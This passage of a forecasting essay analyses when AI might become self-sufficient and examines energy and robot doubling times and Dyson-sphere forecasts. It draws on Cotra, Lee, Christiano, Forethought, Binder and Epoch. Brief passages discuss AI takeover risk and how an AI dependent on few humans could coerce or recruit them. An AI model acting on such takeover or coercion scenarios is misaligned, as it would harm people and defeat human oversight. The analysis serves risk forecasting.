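| Before adequacy | 200 | 0 | −100% | −50% |
| Adequacy | 250 | 5 | −98% | −60% |
| Parity | 400 | 120 | −70% | −75% |
| Nearly full automation | 800 | 640 | −20% | −88% |
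| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | +5% | −90% |

At parity, the factory would still depend heavily on people, since it would lose 70% of its output without them. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The case in the fourth row would meet that threshold.

Greenblatt's version of parity uses 2020 as its point of comparison, which matters in a factory. A modern chip plant would make nothing without its computers and robots, so if "losing the AI" meant losing all of them, the plant would reach parity as soon as machines alone could make a single wafer. The fixed budget also matters, because if a factory could keep its staff at no cost and ignore them, having them would never reduce its output.

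### Six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for the rest of the economy. Her rough estimates from April 2026 are below, with the two median dates as Redwood Research reports them.

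| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, possibly already | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

Cotra thought that if AI agents had to replace all human AI researchers, they would probably get stuck and research would stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Observers will probably miss the exact date when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it.

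She expects progress to speed up greatly at research parity, when AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting AI could learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots or other machines for it to control.

Greenblatt's medians were early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity, though his production milestone also includes winning wars. He points out that subtracting one median from another overstates the typical wait between two milestones, because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time. If two stages are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years, independently, the median for each is 2 years, but the median for both together is 13. Subtracting would suggest that the later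 stage takes 11 years, when its median is 2. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, yet he expects a median wait of only about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. Cotra's median wait between research parity and production parity should likewise be shorter than the two years or so between her dates.

By November, the research dates looked too late, as Cotra's own reading of the METR report implied. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027 is similar to research parity, since both depend on comparing AI alone with people alone. But the new evidence was about research at one company, so it brings the production dates forward only to the extent that better AI can speed up physical work.

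Production adequacy is also slightly easier than self-sufficiency, which requires the AI to make chips faster than it loses them. Suppose the AI population runs on a million chips that last five years each, so 200,000 wear out every year. If machines could make 50,000 a year without people, they would have reached production adequacy, but the number of working chips would fall to 250,000. It might fall further, because fewer AIs would be left to run the factories.

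### Contests an alien could judge

Cotra also argues in Planned Obsolescence that supremacy in AI production would require such a wide range of physical and scientific skills that it would imply supremacy in practically any objective physical contest. A contest is objective in this sense if someone could explain its goal to an alien, who could then judge whether it had been achieved. Her examples include sending something into space, mining ore and terraforming a planet, and human help would be worse than useless in all of them.

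Asking whether an alien could judge the result is a good way to check resolution criteria, because it excludes goals that depend on human taste. An alien could compare the cells of two strawberries or check a model Ferrari against its instructions, but couldn't tell whether Marcus's robot had cooked a good dinner.

The claim doesn't quite follow. Supremacy is about the output of a whole sector, so people could remain better at some of the work if employing them cost more than they added. Engineers might also redesign factories to avoid jobs that robots do badly. An alien could then choose those jobs for the contest, or something that chipmaking never requires, such as heart surgery, judged by how many patients were alive a year later.

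Cotra would presumably answer that an AI able to master mining, construction and chipmaking could soon learn surgery too. This is plausible, but the argument then depends on how quickly the AI learns, and production supremacy is only indirect evidence of that. The claim also needs an exception for goals that mention people, since a contest to get a human to run 100 metres in nine seconds would need at least one human. The claim is also only a comparison with humans, so an AI could be far better than people at terraforming and still be unable to terraform a planet.

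### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discussed self-sufficient AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, after arguing about it on Twitter. Cotra again said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about AI for Understanding AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

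Ege Erdil, the most cautious participant in the 2023 dialogue, has a forecast between theirs. His median for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Few tasks in this field separate two people's views so clearly. If Cotra's chance for 2036 were 55% and Lee's were 3%, which fits what they said, the answer would give a forecaster who began at even odds between their views about 0.28 bits of information on average, more than the intermediate feat in the earlier example. Lee also said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. A question about those abilities alone would have hidden most of the disagreement, which supports Cotra's decision to include deployment.

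They began with robots' hands. Lee said that existing humanoid robots can walk and lift things, but their hands fall far short of human hands, which have many touch sensors and move precisely. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick up something fragile without crushing it. Cotra agreed that humanoids aren't very useful yet but thought the main cause was poor AI rather than poor hardware, as it had been with self-driving cars. Clara Collier, who moderated, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

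Lee later weakened his own case by saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. So robot hands alone probably can't explain a difference of forty years.

Lee had a stronger argument about durability and repair. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Six years earlier, Lee had visited Starship, a delivery robot company whose small robots were already bringing lunch to students at George Mason University. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance, reliability and low profits slowed their spread, rather than a missing breakthrough.

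Even if money is not a constraint, repair time can limit what robots get done. Suppose a robot runs for 40 hours before it breaks. If another robot can fix it in 10 hours, a quarter of all robot labour goes on repairs. If the repair takes 40 hours, the robots have no time for other work.

Lee also tended to ask when robots would be cost-effective, which is a higher standard than self-sufficiency. If people were gone, slow and expensive robots would be good enough as long as they could keep up with repairs. In Cotra's terms, he was sometimes arguing about something closer to parity, while she was arguing about adequacy. The two standards are closer than they seem because the robots would have to exist already, and companies won't build millions of them unless they are worth buying.

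Cotra and Lee seem to roughly agree on how long it would take to make enough robots once a good one exists. Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Cotra mentioned current production of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year and asked whether a steady doubling was worth extrapolating. If production started at 10,000 and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. They disagree more about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the working prototype.

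Lee then raised tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

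Lee questioned whether replacing the remaining staff in chip factories would be profitable, because the factories have probably automated most routine work already and replacing the rest might save salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, is preparing to make. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, and suggested that the main obstacle might be the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise. If so, companies have a strong reason to teach that expertise to AI.

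Collier pointed out that the same incentive may not exist for obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Forecasters could test part of this now if a chip company gave a technician an unfamiliar machine and an AI adviser, and measured how long the technician took to match an experienced operator.

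Lee's best argument was that companies can expand their use of machines without ever automating the last 1% of each job. For most work, he said, a specialised machine is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 95–99% of the task, while a person brings it parts or repairs it. He also compared the last 1% with Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago their software already handled 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

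The remaining work is also scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, and other people have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Suppose 100 million jobs are each 99% automated. The leftover work would occupy one million people full time if location didn't matter, but it would take ten million if each person could reach only ten of the workplaces.

This argument counts against Cotra's claim that companies will race to automate every part of AI production, because paying someone for the last few minutes of a job may always be cheaper than inventing a machine to do them. It counts less against self-sufficiency itself, which only requires that AI be able to do the work without people. Companies might employ people for those last few minutes even though robots could do the work slowly or badly.

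Finally, Cotra said that AI might not need humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in research that led to small, self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, much like the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky expects. Lee thought enough intelligent AI would probably find something eventually, but that developing a new kind of technology could take decades. He had already compared the problem to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Similarly, a robot made of steel and plastic may never match a human hand, which can heal itself.

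If Lee's comparison is right, Cotra's alternative route deserves more attention, because it would use materials more like those of living things. But that part of her forecast can't be tested with data about robots.

### What would change their minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would look for over the next two or three years. Cotra wanted to know why robots lack good hands, and whether $100 million would be enough to build a good one. She would also follow improvements in hands, the number of humanoids made, and progress in general-purpose robot control. Google DeepMind had recently shown robots using such control to cope with small changes to their surroundings. If that technology stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoids. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was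 wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

Cotra and Lee would react differently to specialised machines. Cotra would count it as progress if such machines took over more of the work in chip factories and power stations, and would expect self-sustaining AI to take longer if automation as a whole stopped spreading. Lee called humanoids the "canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. A boom in factory robots but not humanoids could therefore push their forecasts further apart, which would make it what the Forecasting Research Institute calls a divergent crux.

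### How many humans AI still needs

Cotra said weaker milestones would probably be more useful for policy than complete self-sufficiency. She wants someone to map the AI supply chain, record what people and machines do at each step, and work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Researchers could then track how many people are still needed. She guesses that the number is tens of millions today, and Lee agreed.

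The number of people an AI would still need to sustain itself could show progress long before any AI became self-sufficient. It would also matter for safety, because an AI could coerce or recruit a few thousand people much more easily than a million.

The skills of those people matter as well as their number. Cotra imagined unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He doubted that thousands of people would be enough, even with millions of robots helping, and thought the number needed was probably in the millions or higher. Lee would have to explain how AI had dealt with the scattered jobs if the number fell from tens of millions to 50,000 by 2031, and Cotra would have to explain why companies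 hadn't replaced the remaining workers if it stayed in the millions while robots improved.

Forecasters would first have to fix the size of the AI population, because a tenfold increase in AI could raise the number of workers needed even if each worker supported more AIs. They would also need a rule about indirect work. A strict count would include the farmers who feed a miner in Chile and the people who make the farmers' tractors. The count should probably leave out the farmers and tractor makers, because nobody would need to feed the miner once a robot had taken over the job. But the smaller number would understate how many people AI depends on until then.

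## Energy use, robot doubling times and Dyson spheres

A self-sufficient AI only has to replace its hardware slightly faster than it wears out. Some forecasters instead ask when AI will have made industry a thousand times bigger, or big enough to build a Dyson sphere. The answers depend mainly on how fast machines can build more machines.

### Christiano's Dyson sphere forecast

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano when an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere. Christiano took this to mean an energy supply about a billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or roughly half the Sun's output. He gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He said the figures were six to nine months old and later called them "pretty made up".

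When Patel pressed him on the numbers, Christiano talked almost entirely about AI. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be clever enough to do human jobs within about four years, and a 50% chance that companies could put it to work without much extra engineering. Together these give 25%, and he subtracted more for deliberate slowdowns, slow adoption and delays in building larger models. He noticed that numbers like these would imply about 60% by 2040 rather than 40%, and didn't know which he would endorse on reflection.

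Patel pointed out that building the sphere added only about two years to the forecast. Christiano replied that this was probably long by the standards of Patel's other guests. He was counting from when AI could do much of the work people are paid for. If the count started when AI could do all human cognitive work, he expected the wait to be weeks or months, because the explosion would already be far advanced.

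Christiano's recent warnings are about AI itself, not energy. In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a report on his November 2026 lectures in Toronto, he says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Neither event requires new power stations, so these forecasts don't directly replace his earlier ones. But in 2023 he said that a sphere by 2030 would probably need AI doing human jobs by about 2027. He now thinks something far more capable may exist by then, so his 15% estimate is a poor guide to his current view.

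Christiano also objected to the question, saying that the ability to build a Dyson sphere was a property of a civilisation because it depends on a lot of physical infrastructure. Similarly, no engineer can build an airliner alone, however talented, but a country with enough factories can. If the same AI took charge of 10,000 robots in one world and 100 million in another, and the number of robots doubled every year in both, the first world would be about 13 years behind the second.

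The AI's intelligence would still matter, since a smarter AI might find ways to make the robots double faster. A forecaster can account for both by estimating when AI will be able to run industry, how much industry there will be then, and how quickly it will double.

### A thousand times more energy

In a 2023 dialogue, the forecasters Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

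Their medians for the automation of remote jobs were only 36 years apart, so they also disagreed about how long after that energy use would take to grow. Kokotajlo's median dates for the two events were about four years apart, and Erdil's about 114. Subtracting medians exaggerates waits like these, but it can hardly explain a difference of a century. In early 2025 Erdil's median scenario had remote jobs completely automated in 30 years instead of 40, which presumably brings his energy date forward too.

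Erdil's main argument in the dialogue was a general scepticism of arguments with wild conclusions. He said people can tell a convincing story for a thousandfold rise in ten or twenty years and another against it, and he didn't trust himself to judge between them. He compared this to an investor who partly defers to the market because their own model may be wrong. The reply was that building and debating models is a better guide to truth than how wild a conclusion seems. The three then agreed to discuss remote jobs instead, so they never fully debated the energy question.

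Some LessWrong readers doubted that world energy use could rise a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years. One gave it less than a 0.1% chance, noting that energy use had grown only tenfold in the previous century and that its fastest doubling took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978. The same reader added that a large power station takes five to ten years to build, and that known reserves of coal, oil and gas would run out in about three months at 1,000 times present consumption. Another sceptic argued that even with a complete blueprint, the Manhattan Project would probably have needed four years to build the first atomic bomb.

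Kokotajlo agreed that nothing like today's industrial society could grow a thousandfold in 20 years. He was imagining a million superintelligences, with a country's workforce at their command, designing an economy that grows much faster. Another reader said the total mass of a fruit fly population can double every two days. The sceptics' evidence about how fast people build things was good, but it doesn't show how fast a very different kind of industry could grow. The fruit flies show that rapid copying is possible, but not that anything able to build a power station could copy itself that quickly.

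The figure of 1,000 also assumes that industry would spread across the oceans or into space, or that its owners would accept a much hotter planet. One reader explained the figure as roughly the amount of sunlight that reaches the Earth, but that is about 8,500 times present energy use. Much of that sunlight falls on the sea or never reaches the ground, and solar panels waste most of the rest, so covering all the world's land with them would supply only about 300 times present use. Fusion could supply the full thousandfold, but its waste heat would add about a sixth to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C. A very capable AI might stop at 200 times present use because nobody wanted to go further.

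In January 2025 a reader offered Kokotajlo a €10,000 bet that energy use in 2027 would not reach about 32 times its 2023 level, which is where it would be if it grew at a constant rate to a thousandfold by 2031. Kokotajlo declined because he didn't expect it to reach that level either. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-copying robot economy within another three years. He also said that money would be worth far less to him after AGI, so even a bet he expected to win might not be worth making.

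### Counting doublings

The number of doublings needed to get from present energy use to some target is

*n* = log₂(target ÷ present use),

and the time needed is *n* multiplied by the doubling time. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts, or 19 trillion times as much.

| Target | Multiple of present use | Doublings | One every 20 years | One every year | One every month |
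|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold rise | 1,000 | 10 | 200 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,500 | 13 | 260 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 44 | 880 years | 44 years | 3 years 8 months |

At its fastest, world energy use has doubled in about 20 years, and the most recent doubling took about 40. Erdil, the most cautious of the three forecasters, gave a median of 2177, which leaves 154 years for ten doublings, or about 15 years each. Even he was therefore forecasting a century and a half of faster growth in energy use than the world has ever had.

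Kokotajlo's later account has ten doublings in about three years after superintelligence, or one every 3.6 months. Industry would have to double every 17 days to go from present energy use to capturing the Sun's whole output within two years.

Nearly all of a Dyson sphere would be built in the last six months. At one doubling every 17 days, the collectors would supply only about 1/2,000 of their final energy output six months before completion. The table also shows that 31 of the 44 doublings come after industry uses as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Most of the growth would therefore have to happen in space, where nobody has yet run heavy industry such as steelmaking.

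### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the growth into three stages. It presents its conclusions as rough.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, much as Cotra imagined, and could also reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that workers would become twice as productive, that better management would triple firms' productivity, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken the office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The note multiplies these gains, but they may overlap, since some of the best workers are productive partly because they work for the best firms.

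In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of mines, factories and machines would produce everything in the network, including more robots, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, if it proves feasible, because smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster.

Forethought estimates how long the first robot doublings would take in two ways. American manufacturers produce goods worth about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so factories could in principle reproduce themselves in two years, and perhaps in one or less if AI ran them better and around the clock. The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the time needed to build new factories raises the estimated doubling time to about a year. The main text gives a doubling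 time of "the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years". A target ten doublings away would take 10 years at one year per doubling and 30 years at three, unless growth accelerates.

Forethought expects growth in the number of robots to accelerate, because manufacturers tend to become more efficient as they produce more. In the economy as a whole, production has had to double about three times for costs to halve. If robots followed the same pattern, their doubling time would halve after every three doublings. The note bases its lower limit on the doubling time on animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the note suggests a limit of days or weeks. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

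These assumptions allow a rough calculation. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and it never falls below a week. If energy use grew at the same pace, it would reach 1,000 times the present level after 5.4 years and the Sun's whole output after 6.4. The first ten doublings would take more than five years, and the other 34 would take about one. Whether a Dyson sphere "within two years" is plausible therefore depends on when the two years begin. On these numbers, two years would be far too short for an economy of today's size, but about right for one that had already grown 64-fold.

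The learning curve is the weakest part of the argument. Forethought extrapolates a range of curves to the largest number of robots the Earth could support and gets doubling times from a few days on the most cautious curve to less than a second on the most aggressive. Nobody could build a robot factory in less than a second, so the curves must stop applying at some point, and only the comparison with animals sets the limit. Forethought also warns that other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

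The number of robots can also double many more times than energy use does. Forethought's maximum is 100 trillion humanoids running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots takes 30 doublings. But 5% of the sunlight is only about 500 times present energy use, or nine doublings, so the thousandfold question would still resolve "no".

### Binder's input-output model

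In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates doubling times from official statistics. Binder assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do and can therefore control robots, but assumes no superintelligence or new technology.

It relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, an aluminium smelter needs ore, electricity and machines, and making the machines takes steel. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind the article, Binder assumes that a robot or an AI replaces every worker and calculates the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced.

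With American production methods from 2017, output would double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and lacks the workers to staff many more factories.

Some assumptions affect the doubling time less than one might expect. If owners reinvested only half their output, it would be 20 months. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the growth rate, because they are a small part of the total. This weakens Lee's argument that robots are too expensive and fragile, at least once they can do the work. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power has a larger effect and brings the doubling time closer to two years.

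The first doubling would be slower because today's economy produces a lot of housing, healthcare and consumer goods, and relatively few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AGI arrived and again two years after that. In the model, output of machinery and metals would double within months because other industries need them to expand.

Some tasks might be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, since everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. This argument is strongest if the remaining tasks are easy to learn and close together, and weaker for the scattered jobs that Lee described.

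An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the calculation. Nobody can work out from a maximum growth rate when an industrial explosion would happen, or whether anyone would want one.

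Binder argues separately that this expansion is likely. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, and if the United States gave them up, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, another would be tempted to build them. But this argument is about politics, and the tables provide no evidence for it. To turn the yearly doubling into a forecast, someone would have to estimate and multiply the probabilities that AI can control robots well enough, that governments allow it, and that owners prefer more factories to more consumption.

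### The energy payback limit

Binder has also used energy to derive a limit on how fast growth could become with better technology. A solar panel has to run for some time, called its energy payback time, before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. If this time is *t*, the energy supply can't double in less than about 0.69*t*, even if nothing else limits growth.

For an economy that runs on today's large solar farms, Binder estimates an energy payback time of about 1.6 years, so energy could double no faster than every 1.1 years. Companies build those farms to last for decades, but an economy that doubled every few weeks could use much thinner panels that wear out after a year. For such a system, with storage for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, Binder calculates a payback time of about ten days. The shortest doubling time is 16 days once the calculation includes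 the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in getting materials through them. Other versions of the system have doubling times of 9 to 23 days.

This is almost exactly the pace a two-year Dyson sphere would need from today's starting point. The match is a coincidence, but it means industry would have to grow at about the limit from the first day, using technology that nobody has yet produced on a large scale. Conditions would also differ in space, where collectors would have constant sunlight and need no storage, but spacecraft now take months to carry anything between planets.

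The sixteen-day limit accounts only for energy and excludes advanced nanotechnology. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much further, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. The calculation therefore gives people who expect doublings within weeks a good reply to the claim that energy makes them impossible, but it doesn't show that the rest of industry could grow that fast.

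### How many robots factories could make

Epoch AI's study of robot production starts from existing factories. Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast that number was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
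| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids looks the most dramatic but is the least reliable. Production has grown from a tiny base, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, and that demand for them becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They looked at earlier emergencies for comparison. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold during it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build up, even with enormous government funding.

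Factory construction and the supply of one kind of part would limit robot production most. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. Humanoids also need high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable in this scenario, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

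Ten million robots a year would be 625 times the output of 2025, or more than nine doublings in five years. If each robot used 500 watts on average, ten million of them would use about 1/4,000 of the energy people use now. Forecasters who watched only world energy use would therefore miss almost all of the early growth of robotics.

Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots. Binder assumes nearly the opposite, that robots can do all the work from the start. The two are compatible because Denain and Rivière describe the few years before there are enough robots to contribute much to building more. Their estimate for 2030 is probably too low if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and directs the work, though it would still have to start with existing factories and gears.

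### Why not use GDP?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything an economy produces, is the usual measure of growth. Christiano used it when he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled within a single year. Binder prefers to measure physical output because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices on which GDP depends, as goods become extremely cheap when machines make everything, including more machines. Binder also argues that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much people can build, whatever it costs in dollars.

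A hypothetical economy shows how much measured growth can depend on the prices used. People spend $20 on manufactured goods and $80 on services that only people provide, such as childcare. Machines then raise the output of goods a thousandfold, and the price of goods falls to a thousandth of its old level, while the services stay the same. The economy has grown 200-fold at the old prices but by 25% at the new ones. Statisticians usually update the prices every year, and if goods stayed at 20% of spending throughout, their method would show about fourfold growth.

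If this took ten years, physical production would have doubled every year while GDP doubled every five years. Christiano would have lost a bet on a four-year doubling of GDP, despite the growth in physical production.

Energy use can fall even as people become better off. An LED lamp, for example, gives the same light as an old bulb for a fraction of the electricity. A coal power station wastes more than half of the heat it produces, and some statistics count the wasted heat as energy use, so replacing the station with solar panels can also look like a fall in consumption. These differences hardly matter for a thousandfold rise, but they could move the date of a first doubling by years. A forecaster who asks about the first doubling should use electricity generated, which power companies already measure.

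GDP remains the better measure for gradualists, who expect AI to change services as much as factories. It would reflect a boom in software or medical advice that used little extra energy.

### Which doublings to watch

The first two or three doublings of energy use would be much more useful for deciding which view is right than a thousandfold rise, because the answer would already be clear by then. Each view's predictions depend on when AI becomes able to do nearly all work, including controlling robots, so forecasters should count from that date rather than today.

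Four years after that date, someone with Kokotajlo's expectations would predict energy use approaching 1,000 times the present level. On Binder's model, electricity generation would have just doubled. A gradualist expecting 3% annual growth would predict a 13% rise. If capable AI and capable robots both existed by the end of 2027, electricity statistics for 2031 would distinguish the three forecasts. Capable robots may well arrive later than the AI, which would delay the test.

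Machinery would be an earlier indicator, because in Binder's model the output of machine tools and metals takes off in the first year or two, when electricity has hardly changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks machine tool output has a 70% chance of doubling within two years if an industrial explosion has begun, and a 10% chance if growth is gradual. Starting from even odds, the expected information from checking whether it doubles is 0.30 bits, about six times that of the invented extreme feat. This check wouldn't separate Kokotajlo's expectations from Binder's, since both would predict a boom.

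A first doubling of electricity use could also mislead, because companies might build power stations just to run data centres, without any robots. A judge should therefore subtract the electricity that data centres use. Production of humanoid robots is already doubling every six months, but it could double several more times without persuading a sceptic who thinks the robots are mainly for show. The number of hours owners pay to use them would be better evidence.

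Later doublings would show whether growth was still accelerating. In Binder's model, the second doubling of electricity takes about half as long as the first, because by then the economy is making more of the right things. After that, the doubling time settles at a year or two. Forethought expects it to keep falling as manufacturers learn. A second doubling in two years would therefore fit both forecasts, and forecasters would need to see whether the fourth and fifth took a year each or only a few months.

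## Estimating how long a specified AI workforce would need

Forethought and Binder mostly estimate how fast machines could multiply once AI can run industry. For technologies that nobody has invented yet, there is also the question of how long AI would take to develop them. Cotra has written that superhuman AIs would likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they take over research.

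Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, split this claim in two. The first half is that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build such technologies within a couple of years, and they think almost nobody has checked it. They want some researchers to take one technology at a time and do the following:

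1. **Define the technology concretely.** Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. **State the assumptions about AI.** For example, each AI might be able to replace a remote worker while running on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Researchers could also specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what machines they control.
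3. **Estimate how long these AIs would take**, or what resources they would need.

The researchers would then vary the assumptions, for example by making the AIs a hundred times faster, and see how the answer changes. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, Binder's work on how fast a solar energy system could double.

People can always say that a superintelligence could build such a probe, unless physics forbids it, because they can keep imagining a cleverer superintelligence. Under the proposal, they instead estimate how long a billion AIs, each as good as a top expert, would need to build it if they started with today's laboratories and a million robots. Two people can agree on this estimate even if one expects such AI next year and the other thinks it is fifty years away.

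The condition also exposes assumptions that people usually leave unstated, such as how much equipment the AIs start with, whether anyone can refuse them permission, and whether they may improve themselves during the project. Cotra expects the AIs to develop more powerful successors, so an estimate for a fixed workforce would test a weaker version of her claim.

### Rockets and satellites

Denain and Ho want to add assumptions about AI to exploratory engineering, the method Drexler used in *Nanosystems*. Drexler, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), illustrates the method with spaceflight. In the early 20th century nobody could build a large space vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. This made them confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

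The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy did the basic calculation. In *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903), he first considered the alternatives. Balloons can't leave the atmosphere, and a cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower, firing instruments to a height of 300 kilometres, would make them about 1,000 times heavier during the launch. He then showed that, ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket reaches

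final speed = exhaust speed × ln(1 + fuel mass ÷ mass of everything else).

To reach 8 kilometres a second, about low-orbit speed, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second needs 6.4 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram of everything else. At an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second, it needs nearly 3,000 kilograms. According to Denain and Ho, Tsiolkovskiy found that liquid fuels would be good enough for space travel but gunpowder wouldn't. He said he had not tried to solve the practical problems, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later.

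The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites in a letter that Wireless World printed as *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945). Three relay stations, evenly spaced in the right orbit, could provide television and microwave coverage to the whole planet. Later that year, he explained in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (1945) that a station 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre would orbit in 24 hours and so stay above the same spot. It could broadcast to half the world with about 1.2 kilowatts, less than half of what London's television service needed to cover a radius of under fifty miles.

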